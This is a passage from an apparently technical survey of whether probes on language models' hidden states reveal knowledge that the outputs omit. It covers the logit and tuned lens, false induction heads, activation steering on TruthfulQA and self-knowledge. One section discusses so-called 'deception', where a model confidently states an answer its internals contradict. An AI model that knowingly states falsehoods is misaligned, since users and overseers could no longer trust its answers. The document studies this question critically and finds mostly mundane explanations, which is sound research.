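Results with Llama 3 base models suggest that low output accuracy, like GPT-J's, may understate what can be learned from a model's outputs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that these models often did no better than guessing on three sets of true-or-false claims, even with a carefully optimised prompt. They then searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others, excluding contradictions such as two different answers to one question both being labelled true. The search started from eight random labels and used only the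 model's output probabilities. On mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, the labels it found worked as well as the correct ones for prompting or fine-tuning. The information was therefore available through the outputs, without a probe, once the prompt contained enough consistent examples.

This method shares a weakness with CCS in that it finds whichever concept is most natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

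CCS probes can fail even when the model's stated answers remain accurate. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 that classified basic factual questions with at least 90% accuracy when there was no preceding conversation. They then applied these probes, without retraining, after long conversations in which the assistant claimed to be conscious or a god. Many fell below chance, even on basic science questions unrelated to the conversation. The model still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly, so its stated answers were more accurate than those probes.

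Even a supervised probe could fail this way. Its direction had separated true from false answers, but the ranking reversed after a prompt announced "opposite day" and gave examples of inverted answers. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction may have tracked the answer the model treated as appropriate, which after post-training was usually the true one. Adding opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data gave a more stable direction, but the ranking still reversed for answers about the topic of the conversation.

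This experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, so these reversals may not occur in a base model. But the method would suit a base model better than the one Burns and colleagues used, because it keeps the probe and the meaning of its two ends fixed while the context changes. Such a test would provide the evidence that the original prefix experiment lacks if the base model's answers got worse after false statements, but not after correct or irrelevant ones, while the probe stayed accurate.

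## False demonstrations and the later layers

Burns and colleagues put false answers before their questions, but these had little to do with the task, and GPT-J's accuracy rose slightly. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) ran a more direct test by showing eight base models worked examples of the task itself with wrong labels. They found that much of the resulting loss in accuracy arose in the later layers, so stopping the computation partway through often gave better answers. They conjecture that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one.

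### Examples with permuted labels

Each prompt contains up to 40 demonstrations, each a text followed by a label, and ends with a new text for the model to label. In one version, all the demonstrations are labeled correctly. In the other, Halawi and colleagues swap the labels consistently, so every sports article in a prompt might be labeled "Business" and every business article "Science". They call these permuted labels.

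The experiments used 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. The base models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B and four Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All accuracies are threshold-adjusted.

With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate under permuted labels than under correct ones. The difference was 15 points when the researchers chose each label at random and 12 points when half the labels were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, they also counted how often GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples gave to the input's class. This happened about twice as often after 40 examples as after none, so at least some of its errors came from following the examples.

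This setting is a fairer test of GPT-J than the earlier ones. Guessing would score about 37% on average, given the number of labels in each dataset. GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted labels. The second score is close to guessing, whereas a model that always followed the permuted labels would score close to zero.

### The logit lens

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state it receives:

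**h**₍ℓ₊₁₎ = **h**_ℓ + F_ℓ(**h**_ℓ).

After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the state at the final token position and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U. The result is one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(**h**_L).

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two operations to the state after an earlier layer:

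logits_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(**h**_ℓ).

The lens leaves out all updates after layer ℓ and gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there, which is why researchers also call it early exit. Suppose that after layer 16 the score for "Positive" is 1.2 higher than the score for "Negative", and the later layers lower this difference by 2.0. Ignoring normalization, the lens at layer 16 gives "Positive", while the full model gives "Negative" because the final difference is −0.8.

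Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct answer from the lens is more informative than one from a probe. A probe may rely on directions that have no effect on the output, whereas the lens can only use the directions that the model uses to produce its answers. A good probe should find any correct answer that the lens finds, but it can also find correct answers that the lens misses.

The lens also avoids much of the problem of unequal help, because it isn't trained on labelled examples and the researchers adjust the threshold in the same way at every layer. Correct labels still matter if the researchers use them to choose which layer to report, though this matters less if one layer works across many datasets.

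### Critical layers

With correct labels, the lens's accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it followed a similar path at first and then fell. Halawi and colleagues call the point where the two paths separate the critical layer, which they locate where the difference in accuracy first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The critical layer was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

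They then measured average accuracy after removing different parts of the later layers. These parts include attention heads, which let one position in the text draw on earlier positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. The later layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late MLPs |
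|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers raised accuracy by 10.3 points under permuted labels and lowered it by 1.5 points under correct ones. The gain under permuted labels was 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the GPT-NeoX result may be noise. Removing GPT-NeoX's late layers also helped slightly when the labels were correct, so there is little reason to connect its gain with false labels.

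The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. In every base model, at least one intermediate layer beat the full model on at least 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy ones), and in Llama-2-7B, layer 19 beat it on all 16. The prompt's wording also made a difference. On one set of film reviews, accuracy under permuted labels rose and then fell with 10 of the 15 wordings tested.

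For GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked about as well as removing the whole late layers, while removing the late MLPs hardly helped. The damage therefore came mainly from information that the late heads moved from elsewhere in the prompt, presumably from the wrongly labelled examples.

### False induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which work with a head in another layer to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. Halawi and colleagues looked for what they call false induction heads, which do something similar with classes of text. When the model has to classify "beet", such a head would attend to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and, if those labels were "sport", make "sport" more likely.

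To find them, they gave each head a prefix-matching score:

PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1).

Here, attention means the weight a head gives each earlier position, and the weights add up to one. In the invented prompt below, the next item is "beet" and there are three possible labels. The remaining attention goes to other parts of the prompt.

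| Earlier example | Attention to its label, head A | Attention to its label, head B |
|---|---|---|
| tomato: sport | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| garlic: sport | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| hockey: animal | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| tennis: animal | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| horse: vegetable | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| rabbit: vegetable | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Head A scores 0.60 − 0.20/2 = 0.50. Head B gives the labels almost as much total attention (0.72, against 0.80 for head A), but its attention doesn't depend on the class of the text, so it scores 0.24 − 0.48/2 = 0.

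Halawi and colleagues computed the scores on a toy dataset much like this one. The scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. They then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% and lowered accuracy under correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy under false labels and sometimes widened the gap.

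The five heads were identified on a toy task but also mattered on real ones, so they seem to have a fairly general function. On the toy task, their outputs raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads. Results for single datasets are less reliable. On one set of paraphrases, for example, removing the random heads reduced the gap by 23%.

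Removing the five heads left more than 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed other components, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the network in other ways.

Later work on other base models found a mechanism harder to remove. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% after examples with balanced labels. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a balanced prompt. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% for the balanced prompt. But removing the heads that seemed most responsible did not help and made the model worse on balanced prompts. Those heads apparently promote whatever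 labels the examples contain, true or false.

Liu also used five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels and varied them from example to example. The four models tested gave 42–67% of their total probability to these words and less than 0.2% to "dog". The examples had no single wrong label to copy, so heads that copy one label cannot fully explain the result. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers.

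### The tuned lens

The logit lens works only if an intermediate layer represents words in roughly the same way as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this condition often fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens strongly favoured some words over others until the very end of the network.

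Their alternative first translates the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses:

TunedLens(**h**_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ **h**_ℓ + **b**_ℓ).

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector **b**_ℓ, trained so that the lens's predictions on ordinary text match the full model's final predictions as closely as possible. This training doesn't use the correct answers to any task, so the lens cannot learn a task the way a supervised probe can.

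Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on features the model also uses by erasing directions from the hidden states of Pythia-410M one at a time. The directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most (rank correlation 0.89).

They then repeated the experiment with false demonstrations on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens had not worked. On SICK, an inference task with three labels, accuracy under false labels peaked at about 40–45% in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last layer. This extends the finding to more base models, but the peak is only 7 to 12 points above chance. The replication is also not independent, since Halawi and Steinhardt are among its authors.

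The tuned lens is trained on ordinary text, which rarely contains a long run of mislabelled examples, so it mostly learns where a given hidden state leads in normal contexts. When it decodes the correct answer from an intermediate layer on a misleading prompt, this may be the answer that such a state usually leads to, and not necessarily one the model has already reached.

### Does the model know the answer and then overwrite it?

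Accuracy may rise and then fall because the early layers have not yet taken the false labels into account. To follow the examples, the model has to work out which class each one belongs to, connect that class with its label, and carry the result to the position where it must answer. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model encodes whether an example is correct only after the critical layers, so only later attention heads can use that information. If so, the intermediate answer is roughly what the model would say without having considered which labels go with which class. The rise and fall in accuracy need not mean that the model worked out the right answer despite the false labels and then replaced it.

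The correct answer is still easier to read from the intermediate state than from the output, so there is a gap between the two. Halawi and colleagues did not train a probe, but a good one should do at least as well as the lens at the same layer. For GPT-J with permuted labels, this suggests a gap of around ten points or more between the accuracy of a probe and that of the model's output.

Stopping early, however, recovered only 37% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels in GPT-J, 22% in GPT2-XL and 5% in GPT-NeoX. Full recovery should not be expected, because part of the gap exists because correct examples improve accuracy. But at layer 16, GPT-J was right only 47.7% of the time under permuted labels, about 11 points better than guessing. A model that knew most of the answers at that layer should do better, unless the lens fails to detect much of the information in the state.

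Liu reports a much sharper pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens favoured "dog" for nearly every description of a dog, whether the examples had balanced labels or only the label "cat". By layer 14, it favoured "dog" for none of them after the "cat" examples. Liu takes this as evidence that the model computes the correct answer and then discards it. But the figures cover only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" for every animal would also score 100%, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can be biased in this way. Accuracy also fell to 49% after balanced examples, so the later layers lost the answer about half the time even without a misleading prompt.

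### Copying as the right response

Another objection is that the model's final answer may not be a mistake. If 40 examples in a row label sports articles "Business", the next sports article will probably get the same label. A base model predicts text, so "Business" is a good prediction, but it tells us little about what the model takes the article to be about. The label-flipping tests in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) count adopting the flipped labels as a success.

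Halawi and colleagues reply with a control experiment. On a set of film reviews, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no connection to the task. If the model were only learning a new set of labels, the lens should show the same pattern for the words and the letters. But under permuted labels, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the words. They conclude that the meaning of the labels matters.

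This shows that the early layers use the ordinary meanings of "Positive" and "Negative", but not that the later layers are doing anything wrong. Accuracy also declined in the later layers when the labels were "A" and "B", although neither letter is a truer name for a favourable review. The later layers therefore learn the prompt's labelling even when it contains no falsehood. A model that first classified a review in the usual way and then applied the prompt's labels would produce both results.

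The effect of random labels is harder to explain as sensible relabelling, because they contain no rule to follow. Random labels still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and stopping at an earlier layer still helped. But a good predictor should become less sure of the next label after seeing random ones, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

More recent models do not simply adopt a new labelling either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with flipped labels. On two sets of film reviews, only about half of its answers followed the flipped labels, so the ordinary meanings of the words still had a strong influence. The paper's main claim, that models "override" label meanings exactly 0% of the time, is true by definition, because an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the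 flipped one, which is impossible.

### The same kind of heads in useful tasks

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which the examples in the prompt clearly show that the model should depart from the usual answer. They gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The usual answer is 6, but 7 fits the pattern. All six models they tested picked up the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples. Most were base models, including Gemma-2 9B, which they examined in detail.

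The internal process resembles the one in Halawi and colleagues' experiment. Ye and colleagues used the logit lens to compare Gemma's computation after ordinary sums with its computation after shifted ones. They found that the two began to diverge clearly after layer 25 of 42, and infer that the model does the ordinary addition first and adds one later. On their account, one group of attention heads detects that each example's answer differs from the expected sum, and a second group carries this information to the final equals sign.

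Replacing the outputs of six heads in the second group with outputs from ordinary addition reduced accuracy on the shifted sums from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

The same six heads also contributed to solving a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, multiple-choice questions with the answer letters shifted by one, and addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 = 50. Accuracy dropped substantially on each task when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. They did not test GPT-J's five heads, so their warning is based on the similarity between the two mechanisms.

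Their result also bears on what a correct intermediate answer means. In the shifted sums, 6 is a step on the way to 7, and nobody would say that the model knows the answer is 6 but says something else. Ye and colleagues describe the permuted-label task in the same terms, as

z = f(g(x)),

where g classifies the text and f swaps the labels. On this description, the intermediate layers contain the result of g, and the later layers apply f as the prompt demands. The lens results fit this account as well as they fit the idea of a known truth giving way to imitation. They would favour the second idea only if the prompt left no doubt that the model should give the true label, and 40 consistently mislabelled examples suggest the opposite.

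### Instruction-tuned versions

Halawi and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions of three of their models. For each version, they report an intermediate layer and how many of 16 tasks that layer beat the full model on under permuted labels.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layer 16, 15 tasks | Layer 17, 13 tasks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Layer 27, 14 tasks | Layer 32, 11 tasks |
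| GPT2-XL | Layer 36, 13 tasks | Layer 7, 12 tasks |

They conclude that instruction tuning does not seem to affect the pattern. Tuning does not create the pattern, since all eight base models show it. Whether tuning makes the effect larger or smaller is less certain, because the number of tasks is a poor measure of the effect's size in accuracy points. The GPT-2 comparison may not involve two versions of the same model, because the tuned model is listed only as "gpt2" and its best layer is 7 rather than 36, which would suit a much smaller network. None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of rewards for human approval.

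Some separate evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves the path from intermediate states to answers largely intact. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the base model LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of assistant conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's final predictions about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

The format of the prompt can matter more than the tuning. In Liu's experiments, uniform labels in a plain-text prompt still lowered the accuracy of two instruction-tuned models by 52–87 points compared with balanced labels. In the chat format, the difference shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a base model is tested on plain text and a chat model in its own format, tuning could therefore appear to explain a difference that comes in large part from the prompt.

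## Wrong answers to ordinary questions

The pretraining view explains false answers mainly by cues in the text that suggest an unreliable author. A model that labels a sports article "Business" after 40 mislabelled examples may only be following its prompt. A plain question contains nothing misleading, so false answers to ordinary questions are harder for this view to explain.

Probes are also more accurate than base models' answers on ordinary questions, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to more than 20. Two prominent papers report gaps of 40%, but neither is a 40-point gap between a probe and a base model's answers on the same task.

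### GPT2-XL and GPT-J

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al.) provides the cleanest comparison, with tests of two older base models on three datasets. For BoolQ and CREAK, it compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". For SciQ, which has several wrong answers per question, it compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. The probe was a logistic regression trained on separate questions from the same dataset. Its input was the last layer's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer.

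| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 2.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 4.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | 12.4 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 20.6 |

The average gap is 7 points, and four of the six are below 5. Both large gaps come from CREAK, where the outputs did about as well as guessing. SciQ only required the models to assign one answer a higher probability than another, which is close to what they do in pretraining. For CREAK, they had to follow each claim with "true" or "false" and base the label on the claim. BoolQ used the same two labels, but the probes did hardly better than the outputs. Two quite different models both scored 61.8% on BoolQ, which suggests that each gave nearly every question the same label.

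Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. On CREAK, fine-tuning raised stated-answer accuracy by about 16 points, more than the original 12-point gap. This suggests that the probe's advantage on CREAK comes largely from its training examples. It does not prove that the labels alone explain the gap, because the fine-tuned model is no longer a base model and may have learned new facts.

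### Three kinds of mismatch

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a language model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a high probability, while a probe on its hidden states rates "no" as more likely. Sting was the singer of the band The Police, which may explain the error. The paper distinguishes three ways in which a probe can be right when the output is wrong. Cases like this have led some researchers to describe models as lying, but that word fits only some of the three.

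**Confabulation** is a disagreement in which the output is wrong and the probe is unsure. In an invented version of the Sting example, the output gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the probe gives "no" 55%, so the probe is right, but only by a small margin.

**Deception** is a disagreement in which the probe and the model's stated answer are both confident and the probe is right, for instance when the model confidently answers "yes" but the probe correctly gives "no" a probability of 95%. Liu and colleagues take the term from earlier work and do not mean that the model intends to mislead anyone. They regard this kind of disagreement as necessary, but not sufficient, for saying that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

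**Heterogeneity** means that whether the output or the probe is more accurate can vary between groups of questions. The output might do better on physics and the probe on biology. If the dataset contains more biology, the probe will have higher overall accuracy despite being less reliable on physics.

Only deception resembles hidden knowledge, and it was rare outside CREAK. Even on CREAK, the probe made many errors of its own.

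A probe and the model's output can correct each other when they fail on different questions. For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging their probabilities raised accuracy from the probe's 88.6% to 90.5%. For GPT2-XL, it rose from 78.8% to 79.7%. On BoolQ and CREAK, averaging added at most 0.3 points. Averaging can help just by cancelling random errors, so a small gain is weak evidence for two separate sources of information. Still, if the output were only a distorted copy of what the probe reads, averaging it in should not help much.

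### How much calibration explains

Liu and colleagues attribute the probes' success largely to better calibration. The probabilities from GPT-J's probes matched how often the probes were right, while those from its outputs matched reasonably well only on SciQ. The paper does not quantify how much of the gap this explains.

Better calibration does not raise accuracy by itself, but it helps show where the probe's extra correct answers come from. Suppose a dataset contains 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and both methods get 90 of the easy ones right. On the hard ones, the probe assigns its preferred answer a probability of 55% and is right 55 times, while the output assigns its preferred answer 90% and is right 50 times. The probe's overall accuracy is 72.5% and the output's is 70%. The whole gap comes from questions on which the probe does little better than a coin toss, so it can be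 explained without assuming that the model knows the answers.

Gaps like those on BoolQ and SciQ could arise this way, but GPT-J's gap on CREAK probably could not, at least not entirely. A well-calibrated probe that is right 71% of the time must have an average confidence of about 71%, so it cannot be close to undecided on nearly all the questions. The outputs were right only 50.4% of the time, so they were probably wrong on many questions where the probe was confident. The most likely explanations for much of the CREAK gap are therefore the probe's training examples and the model's failure to recognise the task when answering, though some real hidden knowledge is also possible.

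### LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger gap, "a full 40% difference" between probe accuracy and generation accuracy on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-7B, a base model. The paper doesn't state which two numbers were subtracted, and none of its main results for the unmodified model gives a 40-point difference. The best probe on a single attention head was 83.3% accurate.

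| Measure of LLaMA-7B's answers | Score | Distance from best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers judged true | 31.6% | 51.7 points |
| Score for being both true and informative | 30.5% | 52.8 points |
| Multiple choice | 25.7% | 57.6 points |
| Written answers judged true, with TruthfulQA examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 33.8 points |

The probe and the model did different tasks, so none of these differences is a probe-generation gap in the sense used so far. The probe was given a question and an answer, and classified the answer as true or false. The dataset averages 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones per question, so a classifier that always said "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The model had to write its own answer, or give the true answer a higher probability than every false one.

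The multiple-choice score is no easier to compare. Suppose a question has one true answer and four false ones, and a probe classifies each correctly with probability 0.833, independently of the others. It will classify all five correctly only 0.833⁵ ≈ 40% of the time. Ranking the true answer first is easier than classifying all five correctly, but the example shows how far accuracy per answer can exceed accuracy per question.

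The probe's 83.3% is probably also too high. It is the score of the best attention head, which Li and colleagues picked using the same validation data that gave the score. They appear to have split the data at random by question-answer pair rather than by question, so the probe could have been trained on some answers to a question and tested on others. They also report no classifier given only the wording, which matters on a dataset where "no" is often the correct answer.

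Scoring the written answers adds more uncertainty. Li and colleagues used GPT-judge, a pair of fine-tuned GPT-3 models that rate whether answers are true and informative. They checked a set of answers by hand and found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness. Other automatic judges can disagree by much more. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tabulates scores of 59%, 70% and 83% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary answers under three judging set-ups, although its text puts the effect of the judge's instructions alone at 7 points.

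The prompt included an instruction to avoid common myths and six trivia questions with sensible answers, so it did not mislead the model. But the test questions invite misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Text on the web often says the same, so a model trained to imitate such text is likely to make this kind of error. Adding some TruthfulQA questions and their correct answers to the prompt raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 49.5%, which closed about a third of the gap with the probe's accuracy.

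Li and colleagues then tested whether truth-related directions affect the answers. Without changing the weights, they shifted the outputs of selected attention heads towards the average for true answers and away from the average for false ones. This raised the share of true answers to 49.1%, almost the same as with better examples in the prompt. In a separate comparison, they tried several directions:

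| Direction of the shift | Written answers judged true |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Random | 32.3% |
| Found by CCS | 34.7% |
| Weights of the supervised probe | 36.3% |
| From the false average to the true average | 45.1% |

LLaMA-7B's hidden states therefore contain information that can make its written answers more truthful. But shifting them along the probe's direction, which best separates true from false answers, had much less effect than shifting them along the difference between the averages. Some of the improvement came from the model replying "I have no comment" more often under stronger shifts. In the version that reached 49.1%, multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

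The paper's most striking result is for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, whose combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%.

### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* avoids the mismatch between tasks by scoring the same candidate answers with several methods. For each method, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as K, the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct answer scores higher.

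One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B and the probe trained on it scored them as follows:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
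| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above three and ties it with "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers above every wrong one, which this definition counts as perfect knowledge of the fact.

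This result is weaker than it sounds, because K depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the scores or the gap between them. The probe scores both correct answers below 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier it would reject all six candidates. It also scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group".

The reported gap of 40% is a relative increase in K, so if the best output score had K = 0.50, the probe would have K = 0.70, a difference of 20 points. The practical gain was smaller. The models averaged 21.2% accuracy when they took the most probable word at each step. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and picked the one with the highest probability, accuracy was 22.3%, and when the probe picked, it was 23.7%. Most of the missing correct answers never appeared among the samples. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe chose correctly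 32.0% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct) because those are the ones people use, so the 40% is not evidence for or against either account of the gap's origin. Their method would work well on base models, since comparing the probabilities of written answers does not require a model to follow instructions.

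### Evidence from newer base models

Recent results suggest that the gap may be small for capable base models on simple tasks. Villuri and colleagues gave their logic questions to the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in a format designed for text completion. The smaller model answered YES to nearly everything, because its margins between YES and NO were on average 2.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Yet those margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.91, so most of the information about validity had reached the output. The larger model had almost no such bias and answered 91.4% of the questions correctly, so even a perfect probe could beat it by only 8.6 points. They conclude that the shifted cut-off arises in pretraining and disappears with scale, though two models from one family and one kind of task are narrow evidence for that.

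Unusual wording can make a gap look larger. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order and translation, then measured how well ten models still separated them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed almost no gap on the original short statements, where P(True) with six examples in the prompt and both linear and nonlinear probes reached an AUC of at least 0.96. As the statements became less like ordinary text, all three methods got worse, but P(True) declined fastest. A gap between probe and output could therefore grow because strange phrasing affects the output more, even if nothing is suppressing the answer.

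Separation also declined in the other model families, including the base version of OLMo 7B. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline shows that truth had become harder to decode from the hidden states, not just that old probes failed to transfer. This counts against the idea that the model stores a firm true-or-false label for each fact and merely doesn't output it.

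Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models, in default and chat versions, and found settings in which common probes did worse than asking the model directly. They argue that probes with only two labels, true and false, go wrong when a model has no information about a statement. Their datasets include sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which a two-label probe must still call true or false. The same problem arises with real but obscure facts. If a model never learned where Bissau is, a probe that correctly classifies a claim about its location has not uncovered hidden knowledge.

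### Suppressed knowledge or a second signal

On ordinary questions, probes are often more accurate than a base model's outputs, but the gap is usually modest when the outputs are reasonably accurate. Gaps of around 20 points appear mainly when the outputs are close to chance, as with GPT-J on CREAK and on the datasets that Burns and colleagues used. Llama-2-7b is a partial exception. Its outputs were 80% accurate on school science questions, but the probe was 16 points more accurate at its best layer.

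Much of the remaining difference may arise because the two methods use different hidden states. The probability of a written answer is calculated from the states before each of its words. A probe usually uses a state after the whole answer, which can combine information from the question and the answer. People often recognise a name they could not recall. If the same is true of language models, a probe should outperform the probability of writing an answer even when nothing suppresses the truth, and asking the model to judge a finished answer should recover part of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues found this pattern in their instruction-tuned models, where P(True) outperformed the other output scores for every model and type of question.

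This explanation does not work for CREAK, because the whole claim comes before the model answers "true" or "false". The probe's training examples and the unfamiliar format are more plausible explanations.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe on hidden states to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both probes succeeded, and their predictions diverged, so the hidden states carried information about both answers at once. This is consistent with either suppression of the correct answer or two separate routes to an answer. To distinguish these explanations in a base model, researchers would need questions that the model gets confidently wrong even with good examples in the prompt, but that a probe gets confidently right. Probes often fail on such questions.

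LLaMA-7B comes closest to a case of suppression, since shifting its hidden states made its answers more truthful. But a few correct examples in the prompt worked equally well, so the model could already use the information in a suitable context. Its errors also fit the pretraining view, because the questions draw on familiar myths. GPT-J's errors on CREAK fit that view less well, because its answers were no better than guessing. That looks more like failing to recognise the task than imitating an unreliable author.

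## Knowing which questions it can answer

A model's hidden states may also contain information about how likely its answer is to be right. If the model states a guess as plainly as a fact, its output omits this information, even when the hidden states contain no better answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for this self-knowledge in four base models from Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

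### Judging a proposed answer

The largest of these models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. Comparing listed options is therefore easier for a model than judging whether any of them is correct.

To test the harder task of judging its own answers, Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from the model, put it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked the model whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), programming and filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA). Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above one half were far more likely to be correct than its answers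 in general.

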